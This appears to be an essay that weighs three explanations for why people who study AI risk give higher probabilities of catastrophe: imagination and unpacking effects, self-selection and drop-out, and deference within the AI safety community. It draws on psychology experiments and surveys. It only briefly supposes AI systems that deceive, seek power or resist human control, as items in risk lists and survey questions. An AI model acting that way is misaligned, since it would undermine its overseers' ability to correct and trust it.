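*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In one, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the other, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions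 of its win-loss record didn't differ.

Students who also had to explain the event they had imagined made predictions no different from those of students who had only imagined it. Earlier researchers had thought that people became more confident that an event would happen by constructing causes for it, but Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event more likely when it comes to mind easily. If he is right, a vivid story with no argument in it could make a reader more worried about AI.

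*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed studies of this kind and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility express more confidence that it is true. Koehler proposed that they temporarily assume the possibility is true and check how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes what information they look for and how they interpret it, and they neglect the alternatives. On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it.

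The effect can be strong and lasting. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which Lee Ross and colleagues gave people case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later do something, such as commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical but still judged it more likely afterwards. In another study, people who had come to believe a theory by explaining it remained more confident in it a week later.

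Much writing on AI risk gives readers a similar task, which is to suppose that a powerful system with the wrong goal exists and work out what it would do. Doing this for an evening may make a reader more worried for the same reason that Carroll's students came to expect a Carter victory, and people who study AI risk for a living do it far more often.

Yet the same psychology could make newcomers' estimates too low. Carlsmith writes that for years he found AI catastrophe hard to picture, and that he once asked a colleague at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute how to imagine it and was told "whirling knives". He quotes Grace's remark that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract because it is 1935. If people judge danger by how easily they can imagine it, they will underrate dangers that nobody has seen. Imagining an AI catastrophe would then bring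 their estimates closer to the truth, at least up to a point that the experiments don't identify.

The level of detail in a description creates a similar problem. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so the same event can receive different probabilities when it is worded differently. In their experiments, breaking a possibility into parts, which they call unpacking, raised its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowered it. People give a higher probability that someone died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths.

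One possible explanation is that people take the extra detail as a hint from the experimenter. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit held no hint, but the average estimates for the digits added up to more than 100%. Doctors at Stanford University made the same kind of error when they judged the possible diagnoses of a hypothetical patient, so professional knowledge doesn't remove the error.

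Studying AI risk turns a vague possibility of AI catastrophe into a list of specific ones, including deceptive systems, engineered pandemics, automated weapons and the gradual loss of human control. Support theory predicts that people will give the list a higher probability than the vague possibility, even if they learn nothing about how likely any item is. The theory may also help explain why respondents to the AI Impacts surveys gave loss of control a higher median probability than the broader event that contains it.

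But here too, the higher number isn't necessarily wrong. If someone's estimate for "natural causes" rises because the longer phrase reminds them of cancer, the reminder has improved their estimate. When the estimates for a complete set of outcomes add up to more than 100%, at least one must be too high, but the sum doesn't show which one. People who have studied AI risk could check their own estimates by also listing the ways things might go well, such as slow progress, successful oversight, systems that never develop goals, or governments that step in after a small accident, and seeing whether their number falls.

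### Telling thought from learning

To separate learning from the effect of thought alone, a researcher would need to vary the quality of the arguments while keeping the amount of thought the same. For example, some participants could read a sound argument about AI risk while others read an equally long and vivid one with a serious flaw. If people are learning, the sound argument should move them more. If thought alone raises estimates, both arguments should have about the same effect. Another group could imagine a catastrophe without reading any argument, which would show how much of the rise comes from imagination. Carroll made a similar comparison with students and found that explaining an event added nothing to the effect of imagining it.

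In the experiments that Hirt and Markman review, people showed less bias after explaining one outcome and then an opposite one. In their own three experiments, the second outcome didn't have to be the opposite of the first to reduce bias, but it did have to seem plausible. Explaining a second outcome led people to consider others that nobody had mentioned.

For AI, this suggests asking people who have just read the case for danger to explain in detail how advanced AI might turn out well. If their estimates then return to their original level, the reading probably raised them by making catastrophe easier to picture. If the estimates stay higher, the arguments themselves probably account for some of the increase. Checking the estimates again later would not be enough to separate these explanations, since the effects of explaining something can also last.

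The survey evidence fits either explanation. The 2023 respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates for very good outcomes as well as for extinction or disempowerment. They may have done so because they had imagined both extremes, or because they had learned how large the effects of AI might be.

### The opposite diagnosis

Many AI researchers think that ignorance about AI raises people's estimates of risk rather than lowering them. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research".

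| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Almost entirely | 10.7% |
| To a large extent | 44% |
| Somewhat | 29.1% |
| Not much | 14.6% |
| Hardly at all | 1.6% |

So 54.7% attributed these concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstanding. This is also a theory about learning, but it predicts the opposite result. If worried people picture AI as something out of a film, learning how the systems work should calm them.

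The question doesn't specify whose concerns it covers, and Grace and colleagues suggest that the answers may reflect a belief that the general public misunderstands AI. A researcher could believe that about newspaper readers and still think a safety specialist's concerns are reasonable. "Future risks" is also much broader than extinction. Some respondents may have had in mind people who expect chatbots to become conscious, or to take every job next year. The 54.7% is therefore good evidence that researchers think public worry is poorly informed, but weak evidence about why people who have studied AI risk are more worried than people who haven't.

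Many researchers also seem to take a central argument seriously once they see it. The same survey summarized the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". About 54% of respondents called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% said it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on those other problems.

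Their answers about future AI systems point to a more specific disagreement. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. The only trait with a median answer below "even chance" was taking actions to gain power, which is central to the argument for extinction. The survey answers don't distinguish researchers who doubt this premise because nobody has explained instrumental convergence to them from those who know the argument well and think real systems won't behave like the agents it describes.

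People worried about AI catastrophe think sceptics haven't read the safety arguments, and sceptics think the worried don't understand the technology. Both could be partly right, since someone can know the arguments well but not the technology, or the reverse. Researchers could test both theories by teaching each group what it supposedly lacks. Sceptics who learn the safety arguments should become more worried if the first theory is right, and worried people who learn how to build AI systems should become less worried if the second is.

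### What the learning explanation predicts

If people learn from the arguments, newcomers' estimates should rise after they read them, even if the newcomers had no prior interest in AI risk and never meet anyone who works on it. The size of the rise should depend on what they already know. Someone who assumed a dangerous AI could simply be switched off should change their estimate more after reading the counterargument than someone who never assumed this, and someone who already knows the literature should barely change theirs. Most of the change should come early, since later reading increasingly repeats the same arguments.

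If people learn from the arguments, good replies from sceptics should bring their estimates down again. Learning can therefore explain the link only if people who have studied both sides still end up with higher estimates, on average, than they started with.

If people learn from the arguments, study should also bring well-informed people closer together, because they are judging the same arguments. A strong version of this explanation already looks doubtful, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have all heard the case for AI catastrophe and remain far apart. In a weaker version, people interpret the same arguments through very different assumptions about what AI will be like, so study raises the average estimate without producing agreement. Even then, most careful outsiders paid to study the question for several weeks should move toward the specialists' estimates, and those who began with objections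 that have good answers should move furthest.

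## Second explanation: the already worried take up the subject and stay

People who study AI risk could be more worried than everyone else even if no argument had ever changed anyone's mind, if worried people are more likely to take up the subject and less likely to leave it. The same happens in other subjects. Most people who study birds liked birds to begin with, and those who get bored leave, so ornithologists' enthusiasm isn't usually taken as evidence that birds are interesting.

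### Why agreement among readers can mean little

People who defend unusual claims often ask whether their critics have engaged with the arguments. The economist Philip Trammell wrote an essay with that question as its title, arguing that the answer is less informative than it seems. Noosphere89 (2025), a user of the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, quotes the core of the essay and applies it to AI risk in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*

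Trammell's examples of unusual claims are that AI safety research is the most valuable use of charitable money and that Sikhism is true. His argument goes like this:

1. People who hear such a claim listen to a first round of arguments and decide whether to look further.
2. How convincing an argument seems to someone is its true strength plus a random error, which averages out to zero across many people.
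3. People who don't find the first round convincing enough stop there. The others tell an advocate what still bothers them, and the advocate replies with a second round.
4. This repeats, so the only people who hear the later arguments are those whom the earlier ones happened to persuade.
5. After a few rounds, most people who have studied the arguments in depth therefore believe the claim, even if it is false.

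The final agreement is weak evidence. Suppose each round of a weak case convinces 30% of its listeners, because random error makes the case seem stronger to some of them than it is, and each round of a strong case convinces 80%.

| People still listening | Weak case | Strong case |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After one round | 300 | 800 |
| After two rounds | 90 | 640 |
| After three rounds | 27 | 512 |

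Everyone who passes all three rounds is convinced, whichever case they heard, so their agreement is just as probable if the case is weak as if it is strong (a likelihood ratio of 1). The useful evidence is how many people gave up along the way: 973 for the weak case and 488 for the strong one. An advocate rarely knows this number, because people who lose interest don't usually report it.

Trammell adds that the effect is worse when the case is a long chain of steps that each seem plausible. The case for AI catastrophe is often presented this way. In one version, people will build AI systems more capable than themselves, these systems will have goals, the goals will conflict with human interests, the systems will seek power, and people will fail to stop them. If 1,000 people consider this argument and 80% of those remaining accept each step, 328 accept all five. The other 672 are spread over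 five objections, none held by more than 200 people.

Suppose a sceptic stopped at the third step, which 512 of the 640 people who reached it accepted. A believer can truthfully tell her that four in five people who considered the step disagree with her, as does everyone who knows the rest of the case. Believers can say the same to every other sceptic. Trammell calls this an "extremely secure-feeling position", and believers can hold it whether or not they are right.

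If each of five steps has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. So if four in five people accept every step, a believer could fairly argue that each step is probably true, but not that all of them are.

Trammell's model assumes that people hear arguments in order and leave at the first one they reject. In a comment on Noosphere89's post, Charlie Steiner suggests that people more often sample all the arguments at different speeds and eventually get fed up with the whole subject. He thinks this makes little difference to the result, and he is probably right, since the people still reading would again be those who liked what they read.

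Another commenter, Raemon, thinks the sceptics' replies are evidence that the case for AI risk is right. Raemon at first hesitated to accept the case, because it was complicated and a clever arguer might have made it convincing even if it was false. Four years of reading the critics removed much of this doubt, because many of them didn't seem to understand or address the main points. More recently Raemon has found critics who do address them, but none whose counterarguments show that AI is not extremely risky.

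Reading what sceptics write is more informative than counting them. But if Trammell is right, each sceptic's objection will look mistaken to almost anyone who knows the standard answer to it, so Raemon would probably have come away with this impression in either case. Noosphere89 replies that bad objections count in favor of an argument, but that the strong selection effect limits how much anyone can learn from them. It would be more informative to have people with no view on AI risk read both sides of such exchanges and judge which side answered the other's points.

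The model also has a consequence that Noosphere89 quotes from a discussion with another user, 1a3orn. A movement that asks newcomers to accept something implausible early on will lose most of its potential critics at that point, so it will hear fewer objections to its other beliefs from people who know it well. 1a3orn compares this to email scams that begin with an unbelievable story, which drives away everyone except the people likely to send money. In a movement, this can happen without anyone intending it.

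These selection effects limit what outsiders can infer from a consensus, but the consensus may still be correct. Noosphere89 points out that in fields where a few people are far better than the rest, a small group with extreme views may have noticed something everyone else missed, or it may have been misled by how its members were selected. Outsiders would struggle to tell which.

AI researchers as a whole don't fit the model closely. If everyone who found the case weak had stopped thinking about it, nearly all of those who had thought about it a lot would be worried, but in the 2023 survey most of them put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome below 10%. The model probably describes people who work on AI safety better than it describes people who publish at machine learning conferences, many of whom have other reasons to keep hearing about the subject.

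### An example in which nobody learns anything

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 800 put the probability of AI catastrophe at 2% and 200 put it at 20%. If 2% of the unworried people and 25% of the worried ones take up the subject, 16 unworried and 50 worried people will study AI risk. Their average estimate is (16 × 2% + 50 × 20%) / 66, or 15.6%. The other 934 people average 4.9%. In a survey, people who study AI risk would give estimates about three times as high as everyone else's on average, even though nobody had changed their estimate.

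Now suppose the 66 people study the subject and the arguments are perfectly balanced. Half of each group find the arguments convincing and raise their estimates by half, from 2% to 3% or from 20% to 30%. The other half cut theirs by half, to 1% or 10%. The average is still 15.6%. Then a third of those who lowered their estimates, 11 people averaging 7.8%, lose interest and leave. The 55 who remain average 17.2%.

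| Group | People | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the start | 1,000 | 5.6% |
| Those who never take up the subject | 934 | 4.9% |
| Those who take it up, before studying | 66 | 15.6% |
| The same people after studying | 66 | 15.6% |
| Those who stay | 55 | 17.2% |

Most of the gap comes from who started reading. Drop-out adds only 1.6 points here, partly because two thirds of the people who became less worried stayed. If all of them had left, the 33 remaining people would average 23.5%.

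In this example, worried people are more than twelve times as likely as unworried people to take up the subject. That may be realistic for a career in AI safety, which few people choose without some worry about AI. But the 2023 survey of AI researchers could be explained if worry made researchers only slightly more likely to take an interest. If people who had thought about the subject a moderate amount are left out, the corrected figures imply that 68% of the researchers who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance had thought a lot about the subject, compared with 62% of the others.

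A link this weak is easy to produce by selection, but it would be just as easy to produce by a little learning.

Drop-out probably affects the AI Impacts survey less than it affects polls of specialists. The survey asked people how much they *had* thought about the subject, so a researcher who studied the arguments at length, found them weak and moved on should still answer "a lot". A poll of people who work on AI safety would miss that researcher. If drop-out has a large effect, polls of safety researchers should show higher estimates than polls of everyone who has studied the arguments.

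### Philosophers of religion

The usual comparison is with philosophers of religion, who know the arguments about God's existence better than other philosophers do and are far more likely to believe that God exists.

In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 14.6% of the 931 respondents accepted or leaned toward theism, and 72.8% accepted or leaned toward atheism. Helen De Cruz (2018) reports in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* that 72.3% of the 47 respondents who specialized in philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of everyone else. She also reports two later surveys with larger groups of specialists. In one, 73.1% of specialists and 23.9% of others were theists, and in the other the figures were 60.5% and 15%.

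An atheist can explain the prevalence of theism among philosophers of religion in two ways. Either the arguments for God's existence are better than most philosophers realize, or people become philosophers of religion because they already believe. The writer Adriano Mannino, in an analysis quoted in Skeptic Ink's *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8*, calls these explanations "expert knowledge" and "selection bias" and chooses the second. The same two explanations are available for AI risk, but many people who find selection bias the obvious answer about God don't find it obvious about AI.

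De Cruz tried to find out which came first by asking the specialists why they had taken up the subject. She recruited them through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and analyzed answers from 139. They answered in their own words, and two graduate students sorted the answers into categories, sometimes placing one answer in several.

| Reason for specializing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Religious identity or experience | 36% |
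| Philosophical interest | 33.1% |
| Education, such as an inspiring teacher | 20.1% |
| Interest in religion as a cultural or historical phenomenon | 14.4% |
| Religious upbringing | 10.8% |
| Spreading or defending a view about religion | 7.2% |

About 44% mentioned religious identity, upbringing or both. One Italian professor described the subject as a way of deepening his Catholic faith by criticizing it. This is strong evidence that belief often comes before the specialism, especially since De Cruz expected people to underreport such motives because philosophers like to think that arguments guide them.

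She also asked whether their religious beliefs had changed. Seventeen people (12.2%) had gone from belief to atheism or agnosticism, and 13 (9.4%) had gone the other way. Mannino took a similar gap in preliminary figures as a sign that studying the arguments moves people away from theism. But the difference is only four people, and if a coin toss had decided the direction of each of the 30 changes, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time.

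In a related comparison, De Cruz found that 12 of the 33 respondents who were atheists or agnostics when she asked used to be believers, while only 11 of the 85 theists used to be atheists or agnostics. Many more respondents started as believers, so the higher share of converts among atheists and agnostics doesn't by itself show that the subject erodes belief. We can regroup her counts by starting view if we assume that everyone she doesn't list as a convert started with their current view.

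| | Began as believers | Began as atheists or agnostics |
|---|---|---|
| Now theists | 74 | 11 |
| Now atheists or agnostics | 12 | 21 |

About 73% of these 118 people began as believers, and 72% are theists now. The share hardly changed, so nearly all of the gap between them and other philosophers existed from the start, as the selection explanation predicts.

The rearranged table also gives some evidence against that explanation. Only 14% of those who began as believers lost their belief, while 34% of those who began without belief gained it. That difference would be odd if the arguments had no force. Thirty-two people are too few to support a firm conclusion, though, and atheists who choose philosophy of religion are probably more open to religion than other atheists. Many of the changes also happened before the person specialized. One respondent lost his faith while reading David Hume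 as an undergraduate, and some may have entered the subject because they had converted.

De Cruz's survey also can't measure drop-out, because she questioned only people who were still in the field. Leiter Reports (2010), a blog about academic philosophy, quotes a philosopher whom such a survey would miss. He had come to regard the case for theism as a fraud, though he thought the people making it were sincere. "I just cannot take their arguments seriously any more", he wrote, adding that nobody should devote academic work to something they can't take seriously. He handed his philosophy of religion courses to a colleague. If several others did the same, the share of theists among those who remained would rise even if nobody had found a new argument for God.

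Trammell's model treats mistakes in judging an argument as random. The research De Cruz cites suggests that they follow people's beliefs, with theists rating arguments for God's existence more highly and atheists rating arguments against it more highly. This makes the filter stronger, because a person who wants the conclusion to be true will probably find all the weak arguments for it convincing, while a person who is convinced by one of them by chance may reject the next.

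### Where the comparison fails

Parents, churches and schools often teach religious belief for years before a future philosopher meets any of the formal arguments. Few people grow up in families that believe AI will destroy humanity, and most who worry about it presumably started as adolescents or adults, because of something they read, watched or heard. Upbringing can therefore explain why a Catholic philosopher began with belief, but not why a future safety researcher began with a 20% estimate.

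The gap is also much larger in philosophy of religion. Philosophers of religion are about 60 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to be theists, while the corrected gap between AI researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI and those who had thought little is only about seven points. But few of those researchers specialize in AI risk, so people who work on AI safety full time are a closer equivalent to the philosophers of religion. Selection among safety workers may be as strong as in philosophy of religion, or stronger.

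New evidence about AI arrives every month, unlike evidence about the existence of God. If AI systems turn out to be easy to control, some worried people will presumably become less worried, and some unworried people should become more worried if systems start to resist control. A group formed by selection can therefore still correct its views. It will do so more slowly if its members interpret events through their existing beliefs, and much of the argument concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

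The comparison also persuades mostly people who think God doesn't exist. They see 72% of specialists believing something false and conclude that a field can go wrong through selection, while a theist can conclude from the same figures that specialists can be right when most of their colleagues are wrong. Readers would have to decide whether God exists before they could use the comparison to settle the question about AI.

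### Selection among forecasters

Sceptics about AI catastrophe often cite superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters tend to give low estimates of the risk. Fear of AI didn't lead them to take up forecasting, so they seem at first to be free of the selection that affects safety researchers.

But a forecaster who becomes worried about AI has a reason to stop forecasting elections and start working on AI safety. Suppose that, of 100 forecasters, 90 put the probability of AI catastrophe at 2% and 10 put it at 20%. Their average is 3.8%. If five of the worried ones leave to work on AI safety, the average among the remaining 95 falls to 2.9%, and AI safety gains five researchers who say 20%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

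The same thing can happen in machine learning. A researcher who comes to think AI is dangerous may move from building AI systems to studying their risks, which would leave the remaining engineers less worried on average. Outsiders' low estimates are therefore not a neutral baseline, because some of the people who would have raised them now study AI risk.

This clearly could happen, but it is hard to say how often it does. AI safety is a small field, and forecasting is usually a part-time activity that people can continue after changing jobs. Self-selection probably affects forecasters' estimates less than safety researchers' estimates, because most forecasters who aren't worried about AI have no reason to leave forecasting, while most people who aren't worried have no reason to enter AI safety. Organizers can reduce the effect by paying forecasters to study AI risk, whatever their prior interest.

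### Does it matter why people came?

People enter most subjects for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of the arguments, and those reasons don't make the arguments worse. A doctor who specializes in cancer because her mother died of it may still be right about cancer. De Cruz draws this conclusion about philosophers of religion. She applies the philosopher Katia Vavova's principle that learning what influenced a belief should lower your confidence in it only if it gives you good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A Christian upbringing doesn't make someone bad at philosophy, so discovering that it led you to the subject is not enough reason to change your views.

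This is a good defense of an individual specialist's belief, but a weaker defense of an outsider who relies on how many specialists share it. The specialist can check the arguments herself, whereas the outsider has only a head count, which reflects who entered the field. De Cruz also warns that specialists who mostly meet people like themselves may overestimate how widely their views are accepted. A safety researcher who has checked the arguments carefully can reasonably keep a 20% estimate, but a newspaper reader would be wrong to treat the agreement of a hundred safety researchers as a hundred independent judgments.

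How much weight the head count deserves also depends on whether people's mistakes get corrected after they enter the field. Cancer specialists see which patients recover, so a doctor who chose the field out of grief will still learn when a treatment fails. *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects*, a comment from the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, raises the concern that effective altruists don't appreciate how qualitative the arguments about AI risk are, or how dangerous this is in combination with selection. Without measurements, nothing forces believers or sceptics to notice when they have misjudged a step in an argument.

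*Ingroup deference*, a post from the same community, argues that if a group held unusual beliefs on a question from the start, its members should move their estimates toward those of outsiders. Someone who joined a community whose members all expected AI catastrophe before they studied it would therefore lower their own estimate. One commenter objects that the group may have been right from the start. He thinks effective altruists are by temperament more open to possibilities that sound like science fiction, and that more such possibilities have come true over the past decade. If so, their unusual starting point would be a reason to trust them more.

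The objection shows that a field can select for a temperament without selecting for a mistake. People who take strange ideas seriously may notice real dangers earlier, but may also believe in more dangers that don't exist. A record of expecting rapid progress in AI is evidence that someone understands AI progress. It is only indirect evidence that they are right about catastrophe, which also depends on claims about goals and control that progress alone doesn't test.

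### Other reasons for entering

Self-selection works as an explanation only if people enter the field *because* they are worried. In De Cruz's survey, a third of the philosophers mentioned philosophical interest as a reason for taking up their subject, and a fifth mentioned their education. People may likewise go into AI safety because they enjoy the technical problems or were offered a job, and those people should start with roughly the same estimates as anyone else.

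People who take up the subject for other reasons would weaken the effect without removing it. Suppose 30 more people join the 66 in the example for reasons unrelated to worry, and their estimates match the overall average of 5.6%. They would make up nearly a third of the 96 students, but the group would still average 12.5%, compared with 4.9% among those who never took up the subject. A few strongly motivated entrants are enough to keep the average high, as long as most people who are not worried stay away.

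Selection can explain why the 200 worried people in the example were more likely to study AI risk, but not why they gave 20% in the first place. Suppose one of them gave 2% until a friend explained the off-switch problem over dinner, which raised her estimate to 20% and led her to start reading. A survey would record her as already worried before she studied the subject, even though she had learned something from an argument, in a conversation too short for the survey to count as study. Trammell's model includes such people, since the first round of arguments decides who goes on to the second.

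If most worried people became worried through a first conversation about AI risk, self-selection and learning are parts of the same process, and the important question is whether such a conversation is a good way to judge the case. If the worry came from films or a gloomy temperament, the gap would be very little evidence about AI. Asking safety researchers what first worried them would help, but people's memories of why they changed their minds are unreliable, and De Cruz notes that they also tend to give answers that flatter them.

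### What the selection explanation predicts

If selection explains the link, people who are about to take up the subject should already give higher estimates than people who aren't, and newcomers in their first week should give roughly the same estimates as those who have studied it for years. The average could still rise with experience if less worried people drop out, but that rise should disappear when researchers include the people who left.

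If drop-out explains the link between study time and higher estimates, people who leave should have lower estimates than those who stay, and their estimates should have fallen before they left. To test this, researchers would have to contact people who used to study AI risk, including those who stopped after one book. If they left for better pay or because of exhaustion, and their estimates are as high as those of people who stayed, drop-out can't explain much.

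The link should also weaken when people have less choice about whether to study. Students who have to read the arguments for a compulsory course should finish with the same average estimate they started with, though some will become more worried and others less. The same should be true of people whom researchers pick at random and pay to study the subject. Trammell expects that most people chosen at random would remain unpersuaded even after hearing every argument. A clear rise in either group's average estimate would suggest that selection isn't the full explanation, whether the cause was the arguments or the people who presented them.

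## Third explanation: people adopt the estimates of those around them

Few people study AI risk alone for long. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) begins with an imagined computer science student who is interested in the ethics of technology. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. She finds web forums about AI risk, decides to work in the field, and takes a job at a company that builds language models, where she reads papers from the forums in her spare time. By then one community has shaped most of what she reads and where she works.

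People in that community often ask one another for their P(doom). If the student said 3% when she joined and says 20% now, the books may have persuaded her, but she has also spent years among people who think 20% is a normal answer. The strongest reason to suspect their influence is that nobody can test a probability of extinction, so she has little to check her number against except her colleagues' reactions.

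### Starting from a colleague's number

Someone who has no idea what probability to give will often start from a number they have heard and adjust it. Suppose a researcher who says 3% joins a team whose average estimate is 20%, and each month she moves a tenth of the remaining distance toward that average. She will say about 15% after a year and 18.6% after two, even if nobody has shown her an argument.

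People in the community know that this happens. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post about forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, advises people who lack the time to form their own view to say whose view they are using. One of its model answers is "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", referring to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a detailed forecast. The post suggests that people should be equally open about this when discussing P(doom).

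In a follow-up survey in October 2022, 91 forum users named the people they deferred to most on this question. The most common answer was themselves. *Deference on AI timelines*, which reports the results, suggests that there may have been more deference than the answers showed, and that people with their own views may have been keener to respond because "it's cool" to have them.

Deference causes the most trouble when people don't notice it in others. Suppose a newcomer at 5% meets five colleagues who all say 20%, and she treats each independent opinion as a reason to double her odds of catastrophe. If the five reached their numbers separately, her odds should rise from 1:19 to 32:19, a probability of about 63%. If four of them copied the fifth, she has only one independent opinion and should be at about 9.5%. In a footnote to *Broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the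 writer says they usually state probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone, to avoid "deference cascades".

### What agreement earns and what dissent costs

Colleagues also control jobs, grants and invitations. Ahmed and colleagues list career advice, prize competitions and large donations among the things that hold the AI safety community together. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX later went bankrupt, committed a large sum to effective altruist and related causes, and many of the resulting grants strengthened the community. Most donors who fund work on a danger believe the danger is real. People who think the risk is negligible will rarely apply, and unsure applicants have a reason to sound more certain than they are.

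The rewards for agreeing can be social as well as financial. On a team where everyone says 20%, a member who says 20% can move on to the next topic, while one who says 0.5% has to defend the number and may get a list of things to read. She is also implying that her colleagues' work matters much less than they think. It is easier for her to say 5% or give no estimate.

When some members of a group keep their estimates to themselves, newcomers can hear a different average from the one the group holds. If six people on a team of ten put the probability of catastrophe at 20% and four put it at 2%, the average is 12.8%. If two of those four keep quiet, the average of the estimates said aloud is 15.5%, and a newcomer will adjust toward that.

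Interviews offer some evidence for and against this explanation. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts about how they expected advanced AI to go. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but there was more opposition to it than the interviewer had expected, and the field seemed more divided than an outsider might infer. The mistakes interviewees saw in their own community included insularity and a lack of independent thought. People who expected to lose standing for dissenting would probably have been less frank, although dissenting is much safer in a private interview than in a team meeting.

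### Which arguments newcomers meet

A reading list can raise someone's estimate even if they judge every item on it correctly. Suppose there are ten arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe and ten that it won't, all equally strong, so that each one multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. Someone who read all twenty would finish where they began. If a course covers seven of the arguments for danger and three of those against, a student who starts at 5% will finish at about 21%. She will have learned something, but the course's choice of arguments will have misled her.

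Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who knew the community well, raised this problem in his 2023 essay *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He was explaining why very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, made him uneasy. He still considered the risk important but thought something had gone wrong when people treated catastrophe as almost certain.

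Sempere argued that a small, intelligent group has spent a great deal of time developing the case for AI catastrophe, while no comparable group has spent as much time on the case against. The imbalance starts with which arguments people discover and grows when they share the ones they find convincing. Philip Trammell's model concerned which listeners stay to hear more, whereas this selection of arguments would affect even a listener who stayed to the end. Sempere also distrusted the community's collective reasoning and its long chains of inference built on imprecise concepts. He acknowledged that he was partly reacting to ideas he had encountered between 2016 and 2019, which people might no longer hold.

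One commenter replied that selection among arguments is a reason to look for the missing ones, not to stop judging the ones we have. This seems right but incomplete. The student at 21% can look for the seven counterarguments her course left out, and if she searches hard and finds only weak ones, she has good reason to keep her estimate. If she refused to update on any argument because someone had selected it, she would stay at 5% whatever the truth was.

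But the reply assumes that the missing arguments exist and that she can find them. If Sempere is right, many of them don't exist yet, because nobody has spent years developing them. Drop-out makes this worse, because the people who stay have less reason to develop sceptical arguments. A student who can't develop the missing arguments herself should probably keep an estimate between 5% and 21%. Sempere's claim may also be less true now, because critics such as David Thorstad have since argued at length against the case for AI risk.

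### An ethnography of AI safety

Ahmed and colleagues studied, as outsiders, how the community develops and maintains itself. They examined web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their study as an ethnography, a method in which researchers closely observe a group's practices instead of testing its beliefs.

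The ethnography's main finding is that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Building the community and producing its research reinforce each other. For instance, a newcomer who enters a prize competition both produces research and becomes a member. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* highlights the close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation that the ethnography describes, and the risk that everyone ends up thinking alike.

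Members have also spread into technology companies, universities and policy organizations. A politician who hears similar estimates from a company researcher, a professor and a think tank may therefore count them as three independent opinions, even though they come from the same community.

The study is evidence that the conditions for socialization exist, but it can't show that socialization raised anyone's estimate, because Ahmed and colleagues did not track individuals' estimates. They also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, such as researchers who focus on present-day harms from AI. Close networks, jargon, prizes and a reliance on reputation don't show that a field is wrong, since cardiology has them too and its conclusions are mostly right. Ahmed is a critic of the AI safety field. The page for a podcast interview with her, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*,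 describes her view that a "spiral of reproduced urgency" props the community up.

### Different numbers at different employers

If colleagues influence people's estimates, people who have all thought about AI risk for a long time should still give different estimates depending on where they work. Some evidence on this comes from *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization known for its pessimism. Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

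| Respondents' affiliation | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All named affiliations except MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| None given | 45% | 35% |
| All respondents | 40% | 30% |

The gap between MIRI and the other employers was more than 50 points, far larger than any the surveys of AI researchers found between people who had thought a lot about AI risk and people who had thought little. Differences in how much people had read can't easily explain it, since nearly everyone in the sample worked on the subject.

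Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, though, and the table can't show why they differed. They may have expected disaster before MIRI hired them, or they may have come to expect it while working there. Bensinger also warned that some respondents may have given higher answers because they knew he considered the risk high.

The full set of answers ranged from about 2% to 98%, which is hard to reconcile with a community that imposes one number on its members. In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organizations would give more than a 10% probability to a similar claim about failing to solve technical safety problems. In his survey, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did so. He thought this partly reflected changes since 2017 and partly cast doubt on his prediction. Either way, someone at the center of the community had overestimated how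 much its members agreed.

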